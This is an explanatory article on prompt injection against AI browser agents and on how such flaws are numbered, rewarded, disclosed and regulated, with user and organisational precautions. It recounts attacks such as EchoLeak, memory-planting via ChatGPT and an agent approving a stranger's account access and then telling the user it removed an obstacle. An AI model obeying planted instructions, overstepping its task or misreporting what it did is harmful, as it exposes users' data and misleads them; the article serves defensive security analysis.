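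Even a perfect version of SPIDES would not keep the garden centre's newsletter from the top of an email summary. The reading model has to read the newsletter to summarise it, and it can obey the instruction there. SPIDES would let the distorted summary reach the user, since showing text isn't an action in the user's account. It would block the request to forward tax documents unless the user approved it. This is a sensible security boundary, because a bad summary does far less harm than a stolen document. But a user who makes decisions from agents' summaries can still be deceived.

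SPIDES also takes more of the user's time and money. It required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The tests assumed an ideal user who never approved a harmful request. Running the models cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as without a defence.

Browser makers can avoid most of these drawbacks by letting the agent do less. Firefox's assistant, which could summarise a page but not fill in a form, had the fewest risky abilities in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests. An agent that acts needs the user's approval most often for work that depends on what other people write, such as answering customers or accepting invitations. The user may have hoped to hand over exactly this work, but code has the least basis here for telling a genuine request from an attack.

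## How are these flaws and fixes made public?

An administrator deciding whether employees may use an AI browser needs to know what flaws it has had and whether its maker has fixed them. Software makers publish this information in a standard form for flaws in ordinary program code, such as one in Atlas.

Atlas let any page on an openai.com address use internal functions that were unavailable to most web pages. OpenAI's forum, at one of those addresses, had a flaw that let an attacker run script there. The attacker could then read browsing history and open or close tabs, according to *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. OpenAI's fix limits the functions to chatgpt.com addresses. The mistake resembles the one behind ShadowPrompt, but Anthropic's fix for that flaw accepts only one address, while OpenAI's still accepts every chatgpt.com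 subdomain.

The entry gives the flaw a number, a severity score, the affected builds and the build that fixed it. An administrator can search the firm's computers for older builds and update them. The same four items are harder to supply for a model that changes on a server:

| Item | The Atlas flaw | A prompt injection fixed by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-11326 | Possible, if someone with the authority to assign one considers the behaviour a vulnerability |
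| Affected versions | Every build before 1.2025.288.15 | A combination of checkpoint, standing instructions and guard models that users cannot see |
| Severity | 6.0 out of 10 | A score for the possible damage, but not for how often the attack works |
| Fixed version | 1.2025.288.15 | At best a date, after which the attack may be rarer but not impossible |

Severity scores are based on a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs the user's help and how much data is at risk. Two prompt injections that could steal the same emails might get the same score even if one worked 90% of the time and the other 1%.

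### When a prompt injection gets a number

The CVE programme authorises organisations, many of them software makers, to assign numbers to flaws. They have to follow the programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 25 August. The rules don't mention prompt injection, but they define a vulnerability broadly enough to include behaviour that lets someone violate a product's security policy, even an unwritten one. An injection that makes an agent forward tax documents fits this definition. The garden centre's newsletter probably doesn't, because the rules advise against counting behaviour that has no effect on security.

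A company can't refuse to assign a CVE number to a flaw solely because it is in an AI system or a cloud service. The CVE system has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Companies should also assign numbers to flaws they have not yet fixed, so the lack of a patch did not by itself disqualify the attacks on Atlas and Claude that Zenity published in August 2026.

Another rule could exclude many injections. Under it, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its code has a specific flaw. So an attacker who gets a page past a guard model has not necessarily found a vulnerability. The gap in Comet's block on file addresses is different because it was a specific mistake in code. The rules don't settle whether a model's trained resistance to injections is also an imperfect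 detection technique, and a company could argue that it is.

The product's maker usually decides first whether to number a flaw. If it refuses to number one that is already public, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a more senior organisation in the programme has to decide whether a vulnerability exists, so a researcher can challenge a refusal.

OpenAI assigns numbers for its own products. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes problems with a model's behaviour or content, such as jailbreaks, and it generally does not number server-side issues. This seems to conflict with the rule against refusing a number because of the type of technology, although "generally" allows exceptions. Under this policy, an injection that OpenAI fixed only by retraining would probably not get a number. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic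 has been able to assign numbers since 28 July 2026 and that its remit covers services as well as software. Anthropic can therefore number a server-side flaw, but it doesn't have to treat injections as vulnerabilities.

Some prompt injections do get vulnerability numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 records under the standard category for the weakness, the newest from November 2026. According to GCVE, one concerns a set of Amazon tools for building agents. A crafted prompt could skip the step where a person approves running code, and Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. The record looks like one for any other software because Amazon could repair the approval step without having to make a model more resistant to prompt injection.

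The figure of 29 undercounts numbered prompt injections because companies can file them under other categories. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to separate attacks on AI from other records.

Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a working group's draft guide, meant to clarify when AI flaws, including prompt injections, should get CVE numbers. The group thought most problems were in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, reasons similarly about attacks that copy a model by querying it. It says the model is working normally and the weakness is in the application's limits on access and output. For an AI browser, this would mean giving a number to the missing check that let the agent send an email, not to the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions. The rule is workable,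 but it leaves that tendency without a public record.

The 2026 records for AI browsers follow this pattern. CVE-2026-11326 is an ordinary access-control error, and so is CVE-2026-0628, which Unit 42 found in Chrome's Gemini panel. An ordinary flaw in an agent that runs on a company's servers can also get a CVE number. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes CVE-2025-7021, a flaw in Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent. The flaw let a web page fill the screen with fake browser controls and capture what the user typed.

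### EchoLeak: a number without a version

The best-known prompt injection with a CVE number affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Security named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee several emails on common subjects such as human resources, so that Copilot was likely to find one of them when the employee asked a related question. Instructions in that email could then make Copilot disclose confidential data.

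Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The company told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected customers, that they did not need to act and that Microsoft was adding further defences.

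The full record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), has a number and a severity score, but it lists only a dash for the affected version and no fixed version. A code within the severity score indicates that an official fix exists, but the record doesn't include the date of the fix or whether Microsoft retrained a model, adjusted a filter or removed the route by which the data left.

Microsoft could have given more detail without inventing a version number. The CVE rules let companies identify affected products by date, so the record could have listed Copilot as affected until a particular day in May 2025. That date would have helped a company checking its old logs for signs of an attack.

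Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US database scored it 7.5. Microsoft assumed an attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data, while the database's staff assumed neither. Scores for ordinary flaws also differ, but the difference usually stops mattering to administrators once they install the fix.

Automated tools can give a record like this too high a priority. GCVE's page includes an estimate of the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, the estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for 94% of the flaws in the system. Microsoft had replaced the vulnerable service 18 months earlier, and no customer could still be running the old one. A firm that ranked its repairs by this figure would put EchoLeak near the top of its list, even though there is no update for the firm to install.

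### What bug bounties pay for

The rules of a company's bug bounty influence which flaws outside researchers look for.

OpenAI has two bug bounty programs. The older one covers conventional security flaws. The newer safety bounty accepts issues that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", including cases where an attacker's text reliably takes over a user's agent, according to OpenAI. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety bounty covered Atlas by name and pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems reported with suggested fixes. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that an attack has to work at least half the time. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information don't qualify.

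The 50% threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could matter, such as an injection on a popular page that works one time in ten. A researcher might be able to refine such an attack until it qualified, but the bounty may not reward that work.

OpenAI's staff can move a report between the two schemes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. If they handle an injection as a safety issue, OpenAI can pay the researcher and retrain the model without a CVE number or any other public record.

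Google divides reports by their consequences. Its AI bounty, announced in October 2025, pays for indirect prompt injections that make Google Home unlock a door or send a summary of someone's email to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Jailbreaks and injections that affect only what the model writes are outside its scope. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the maximum before bonuses, which can raise it to $30,000. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products before the announcement. Its approach suits agents well, because the harm to the user is the same whether the cause was code or training.

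Anthropic's and Perplexity's approaches are easier to judge from individual decisions. In the weeks around New Year 2026, Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt, a coding error in its browser extension, but classed Zenity's injections against the same extension as "informative", as SecurityWeek reported. Both the error and the injections could give an attacker access to a user's email and Google Drive. Perplexity's reporting service gave its highest severity grade to a Zenity injection that stole local files, so Perplexity does not exclude all injections, but it closed LayerX's report about stolen credentials. None of these decisions shows what either company would pay for an injection.

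### What Atlas's release notes left out

The browser's release notes were the obvious place for Atlas users to look for changes, but they did not list the model that OpenAI retrained in December 2025. The first entry after the announcement, dated 15 January, has no agent section.

In February OpenAI listed a reduction in the agent's "laziness" in the notes, so it did not use them only for program code. It told users there that the agent had become more persistent, but did not mention that it had become harder to deceive.

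OpenAI also left an ordinary security patch out of the notes. The first build number in them is 1.2025.295.4, released on 28 October 2025. That build is later than the one that fixed CVE-2026-11326, so OpenAI had fixed the flaw within a week of launching Atlas. None of the October entries mentions the fix, and the public record of the flaw did not appear until 4 June 2026, more than seven months later. The entries for three other builds read only "Bug fixes".

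Users who installed updates were protected anyway, but a missing entry in the release notes is weak evidence that OpenAI made no security change. OpenAI did describe the December update at length, but in a separate article that users would have had to know about.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to start reporting exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

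The reporting duty covers products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the reports go only to the authorities.

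From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. Once an update is available, they will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and how to identify affected products, though they may delay this for good reason until users have had a chance to update. They will have to support a product for at least five years (Atlas lasted less than ten months), unless people are likely to use it for less time.

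A browser or extension is clearly a product under the Act. The model behind it can count as part of that product, because the Act includes remote data processing that meets two conditions. The manufacturer must have developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility, and the product must need the processing for one of its functions. OpenAI's model for its own desktop app appears to meet both conditions. A model that a browser maker rents from an independent supplier may not, and an agent that people use only through a website could fall outside the Act.

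The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, although the Act does not name it and regulators have yet to establish how it applies. The reporting duty is narrower, because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in someone's system without permission. Demonstrations like Brave's and LayerX's would not trigger it, and neither would finding an injection on a web page. If a company's logs showed that an injection had made an agent send a customer's emails to a criminal, the company would probably have to report the vulnerability.

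Some requirements will be difficult to apply to models. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, but a new checkpoint can change both a model's resistance to attacks and its general abilities. They also may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to an assessment of the risks. If regulators treated all prompt injection as one known vulnerability, they could hardly approve any browser agent, so they will more likely ask whether the manufacturer has reduced the risk enough.

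### How much should companies publish?

OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and says that this can protect users. The argument is stronger for prompt injections than for most coding errors, because other attacks of the same class may still work after a model is retrained, and a detailed description could help someone find them. Once a coding error is completely patched, a description of the old attack is of little use against updated browsers. Companies can also argue that users have nothing to install after a server-side update, so an announcement would only alarm them.

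But people outside the company still have decisions to make. An administrator may want to keep an agent out of their firm's mailboxes until the flaw is fixed, or look for signs of an earlier theft. The CVE rules recommend publication when others need to assess the risk, even if they have nothing to install. Zafran, a company that sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, argues that flaws without identifiers take longer to fix because security teams' procedures depend on those identifiers. It also acknowledges that model behaviour is hard to fit into a system designed for flaws with one root cause and a list of affected versions.

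Without an official record, the public depends on the researchers who found the flaw. Willison (2025), in *7 posts tagged “brave”*, noted that Brave's account of two later injections, in Comet and Fellou, did not make clear whether either browser's maker had done anything about them. Other public registers don't provide the missing information. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists no versions or fixes. It also combines LayerX's puzzle with the University of Washington's separate study of the same-origin policy, and describes the harm as real, although LayerX used dummy credentials.

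Companies could publish more without giving attackers instructions. A useful notice would name the updated products and models, give the update's dates, describe the kind of attack it addresses and report test results from before and after. OpenAI's December article covered part of this, and even described the resignation email, but it did not give success rates for the old and new checkpoints. Those rates would have let readers judge how much the update achieved.

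Perplexity has allowed fuller disclosure in one case. It hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers used four prompt injection techniques to extract private information from Gmail, and makes five recommendations for companies building similar products. Perplexity published its own account of its response. But Trail of Bits did not publish the audit until February 2026, about seven months after Brave's first report on Comet, so people who installed Comet at launch could not have known that the testers had already extracted private data from Gmail.

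## What does staying up to date protect a user from?

Suppose Ruth manages rented flats and uses a Chromium browser with an agent. She has installed every update and restarted the browser this morning, and the company has moved her to its newest model checkpoint. She is signed in to her email when she asks the agent to compare three boiler repair firms. Each firm's website contains a different attack.

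### One user, three pages

Criminals have taken over the first firm's site and added a script that exploits a known flaw in the browser engine. Ruth's browser already has the fix, so the script fails every time, whatever the model does. Updating would not protect her if the fix were still in the patch gap or nobody had reported the flaw, although her browser might still recognise the site as dangerous and refuse to open it.

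A customer review on the second site contains instructions to forward Ruth's latest invoices to a stranger. Someone reported this injection months ago, and the company trained its model and guard model on it. The engine displays the review and the tool code passes it on, as they should. The guard model will probably flag the review, and if it doesn't, the model will probably ignore the instructions. Unrevised injections rarely succeeded in the tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, but Brave found Comet vulnerable again after a fix that had seemed to work.

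The third site also has a malicious review, but the attacker wrote this one recently and refined it on their own account until it worked. Training on older attacks may still help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tried other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version would have caught.

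If the guard model and the model both fail, Ruth's invoices are safe only if program code prevents the agent from sending them, or if the agent asks her first and she refuses.

| Layer | Known engine flaw | Known injection | New injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser engine | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Hard boundaries in the tool code | Do not stop it | Stop only the actions they forbid | Stop only the actions they forbid |
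| Standing instructions | Do not stop it | May stop it | May stop it |
| Guard model | Does not stop it | Probably stops it | May stop it |
| Model | Does not stop it | Probably stops it | May stop it |
| Ruth's answer to a confirmation request | Does not stop it | May stop it | May stop it |

Ruth's business partner uses the same product but has not restarted his browser since July, so the engine exploit would work on his computer. He is almost as well protected as Ruth against the two injections, because server-side updates take effect without a restart.

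Some changes still require the user to act. In May 2026, OpenAI told users of its Mac apps to update them by 12 June because it was replacing the certificates that identify the apps as genuine. The replacement followed an attack involving TanStack, a widely used open-source library, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

### What an update cannot undo

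An update can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. If a new prompt injection makes Ruth's AI browser send her invoices to a stranger on Monday, the stranger still has them after the company retrains the model on Tuesday. A stolen password works until she changes it, and a stolen login cookie may work until she signs out of every session. She can apologise for an email the agent sent in her name, but the recipient will still have read it.

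An agent can also give away access that continues after the attack. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 within an open-source framework. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed the export could not proceed until someone cleared an access review, and linked to a screen where another company's software was requesting access to the user's account. The agent clicked "Approve access" and told the user it had removed an obstacle.

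In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and the note supplied a web address. The agent registered the address with the service, which would send the account's future billing events there. All 73 attacks across the two scenarios succeeded. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, the agent took neither action in any of 92 runs.

The test site did not ask for a password before accepting the approval, and the agents had no added defence, so attacks on a commercial product might succeed far less often. But updating the agent later would not cancel an approval it had already given. The user would have to notice the unfamiliar software in the account's settings and remove it.

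### Instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory

An attacker can also leave instructions in the agent itself. In October 2025, within days of Atlas's launch, LayerX announced a way to plant them in ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user for later chats.

The attack used cross-site request forgery, a much older technique. When someone is signed in to a website, the browser attaches their login cookie to requests it sends there, sometimes even when a different site triggered the request. If the receiving site doesn't check where a request came from, it treats the request as the user's own. In LayerX's attack, a signed-in ChatGPT user clicked a link to a malicious page. The page sent ChatGPT a request that added hidden instructions to the user's ChatGPT memory, and ChatGPT could follow them the next time the user asked it something.

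LayerX demonstrated this with a user who wanted help writing a program. ChatGPT wrote the script but added a line that would fetch and run code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT also gave a warning, which LayerX considered easy to overlook.

The flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser, but LayerX thought Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas kept them signed in to ChatGPT by default and rarely blocked malicious pages. In LayerX's test of 103 real attacks, Atlas stopped 5.8%, Chrome 47% and Edge 53%. LayerX described Atlas users as up to 90% more vulnerable. By its figures, Atlas let through about 1.8 times as many attacks as Chrome and twice as many as Edge.

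ChatGPT stores memories with the user's account, so the planted instructions would follow the user to other browsers and computers. They would remain until the user deleted them in the settings, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025).

LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix or said whether it removed any planted memories. The usual fix for request forgery is to make the server check that a request came from one of its own pages. This would stop an attacker from planting new memories, but it would not delete existing ones. To delete them, OpenAI would have to tell planted memories from genuine ones, which could be difficult because both arrived with the user's credentials.

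Two other companies that, like LayerX, sell security products soon published attacks on the same memory, this time through prompt injection. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, describes an attack that starts with a comment on a blog. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarize the blog, a separate browsing model read the comment. OpenAI had given that model no access to the user's memories, presumably as a safeguard. But the comment made the model include further instructions in its answer to ChatGPT, which followed them and saved a memory that made it leak private information with every later reply.

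The leak travelled through Bing links, which OpenAI's link checker always accepted. If OpenAI stopped accepting them, this memory would become harmless without anyone deleting it. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it had found. Its advisory on this attack, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists the flaw as unpatched, but the entry may predate OpenAI's fixes.

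The other attack, ZombieAgent, hid its instructions in emails or documents. Radware, which found the attack, says it could plant rules in the agent's long-term memory that took effect every time someone used the agent. According to SecurityWeek, Radware reported the attack in September 2025 and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. Neither company seems to have said whether the fix searched for rules that attackers had already planted.

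Users therefore have to check their stored memories themselves. Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes that ChatGPT's memory is on unless the user turns it off, so many people will have stored memories they have never read. The end of Atlas did not remove these memories, because they belong to the account. An instruction planted in someone's memory through Atlas in October 2025 could still be there when they use ChatGPT today.

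### What the user cannot find out

Ruth can compare her browser's version with Google's latest release, but she can't check the model or the guard models this way.

A user usually can't find out whether a company has fixed a reported attack. For example, Anthropic may have made a change on its servers since June 2026 that stops LayerX's puzzle attack, but seeing the attack fail once would not prove that it had.

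A company can also change how often its agent asks the user for approval. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that, from the following week, most Claude apps would start new sessions in "auto mode" for customers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated check decides whether each action may go ahead, so Claude no longer asks the user every time. Someone who had left an agent running because it always stopped to ask might not notice that it now stopped less often.

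### Precautions that do not depend on updates

A user can limit what a successful prompt injection can reach. OpenAI recommended that Atlas users run the agent logged out of websites unless a task required an account. Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* recommends logging out of email, banking and social media before using AI features.

Logging out is probably the most effective precaution, because it works even when an injection completely deceives the model. If Ruth had been logged out, the agent could have compared the repair firms just as well, and the reviews could not have made it forward her invoices. A false review could still have led it to recommend a bad firm.

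Logging out of a website does not always cut the agent off from the account. When Consumer Reports asked for a summary of a Gmail inbox, Atlas and Copilot used a signed-in browser tab, but Comet requested a direct connection to the account. This kind of connection gives an app continuing access, so the user has to remove it separately. Logging out of websites also does not erase ChatGPT's memory.

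People who tire of logging in and out can create a separate browser profile for the agent. Each profile has its own cookies, so the agent can use only the accounts the user has signed in to in that profile. The built-in browser in ChatGPT's desktop app works in a similar way. The protection weakens as the user signs in to more accounts there, and it is safer not to save passwords in the profile.

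Users can also restrict which sites the agent may open. This helps if an attack needs to send data to an unfamiliar site, but not if the whole attack takes place within a site the user has allowed, such as their webmail. Avoiding suspicious websites is less useful. Perplexity told Consumer Reports that users could stay safe by "avoiding sites that they don't trust", but Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave pointed out that attackers can put instructions in the comments on legitimate sites.

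OpenAI also advises people to give the agent specific tasks, because broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. The advice is sensible, and a narrow task may also mean that the agent reads fewer pages, but it offers little protection once the agent reaches a page with a well-written injection. One of Hossen's tasks was only to read a page and summarise the next steps, and the agent still approved a stranger's access every time.

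### Do people read confirmation requests?

OpenAI advises users to check an agent's confirmation requests carefully. A request protects the user only if the agent makes it and the user notices that something is wrong.

Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

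One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse each of the assistant's actions. On average, they allowed 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Most (88%) let the assistant telephone the airport, which is fairly harmless, but 35% let it read private messages and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. People in all the groups still felt they had a lot of control.

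The assistant in Yan's study was overeager, and no attacker was involved. Some participants may have welcomed its suggestions, particularly because the money was imaginary. But the results are still relevant to browser agents, because a prompt injection can also make a harmful action look like a helpful extra.

Anthropic paid for a study of whether people notice obvious danger, in which 1,053 professional testers used its coding agent, Claude Code, and at one point saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

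Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But the company's records from ordinary use also suggest that people approve requests out of habit. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. People may pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones.

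Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle an agent's requests for approval. How closely people checked depended on the possible consequences, but also on how much they trusted the agent and how little time they had. The paper warns developers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

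Telling people to concentrate may not help much. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often stopped supervising an agent effectively without realising it.

Supervision does help somewhat. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined web pages designed to push people towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as taking out an unwanted subscription. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the design when supervising an agent. But they concentrated on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page.

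Confirmation requests are therefore a useful last defence against an occasional mistake, but not something to rely on dozens of times a day. They work best when they are rare and state exactly what will happen, for example that the agent is about to send three invoices to an address Ruth has never written to. An agent can also answer a confirmation request meant for a person. In Hossen's result, the service had designed the screen asking for access to the account for a person, but the agent clicked the button.

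Adding a rule to the agent's instructions did not reliably prevent this. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. In another test, the service checked each request against a list of what the user's task had authorised. The agent tried to carry out the attack in all 70 runs, and the service refused every time. Users can't add this check themselves, so they depend on the services where they have accounts.

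### Advice to organisations

An organisation can enforce precautions that an individual might forget. In December 2025, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, went beyond such precautions and said in a report that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists reasons for the pause besides prompt injection, including agents that make expensive purchasing mistakes and employees who have an agent complete their security training for them. A better-trained model might resist more injections but still complete the training when an employee asks it to.

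*Gartner* (2025), a notice from the University of Hong Kong's data protection office, passed on the advice. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was less absolute in its article from the same month, which questioned the use of language models only where an organisation could not tolerate the remaining risk.

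Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn or revised its advice, but the products have changed since. Atlas, one of the two browsers most often named in coverage of the report, no longer exists. Chrome and Edge, which many firms already use, now have agents. A firm that blocks Comet but allows those agents and extensions such as Claude's has not followed the advice.

Administrators can now restrict AI browsers without banning them, for example through the policies in Edge for Business. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise plan administrators before auto mode became their default. In Claude Code, administrators can turn auto mode off or add rules for actions it must never approve, even when an employee asks.

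TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* (2026) advises IT departments that are replacing Atlas to give the agent access only to the accounts and pages each task requires. It also recommends reviewing which applications are connected, which actions need approval and how much of the agent's activity they can see. Records of that activity are especially useful after an attack. If a firm learns in March that an injection worked in January, it needs to know which messages the agent sent and what access the agent approved.

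A ban makes sense for staff who handle payroll or manage other people's accounts, because a single successful prompt injection could do serious harm. It is harder to justify for someone who uses a logged-out agent to compare office chair prices.
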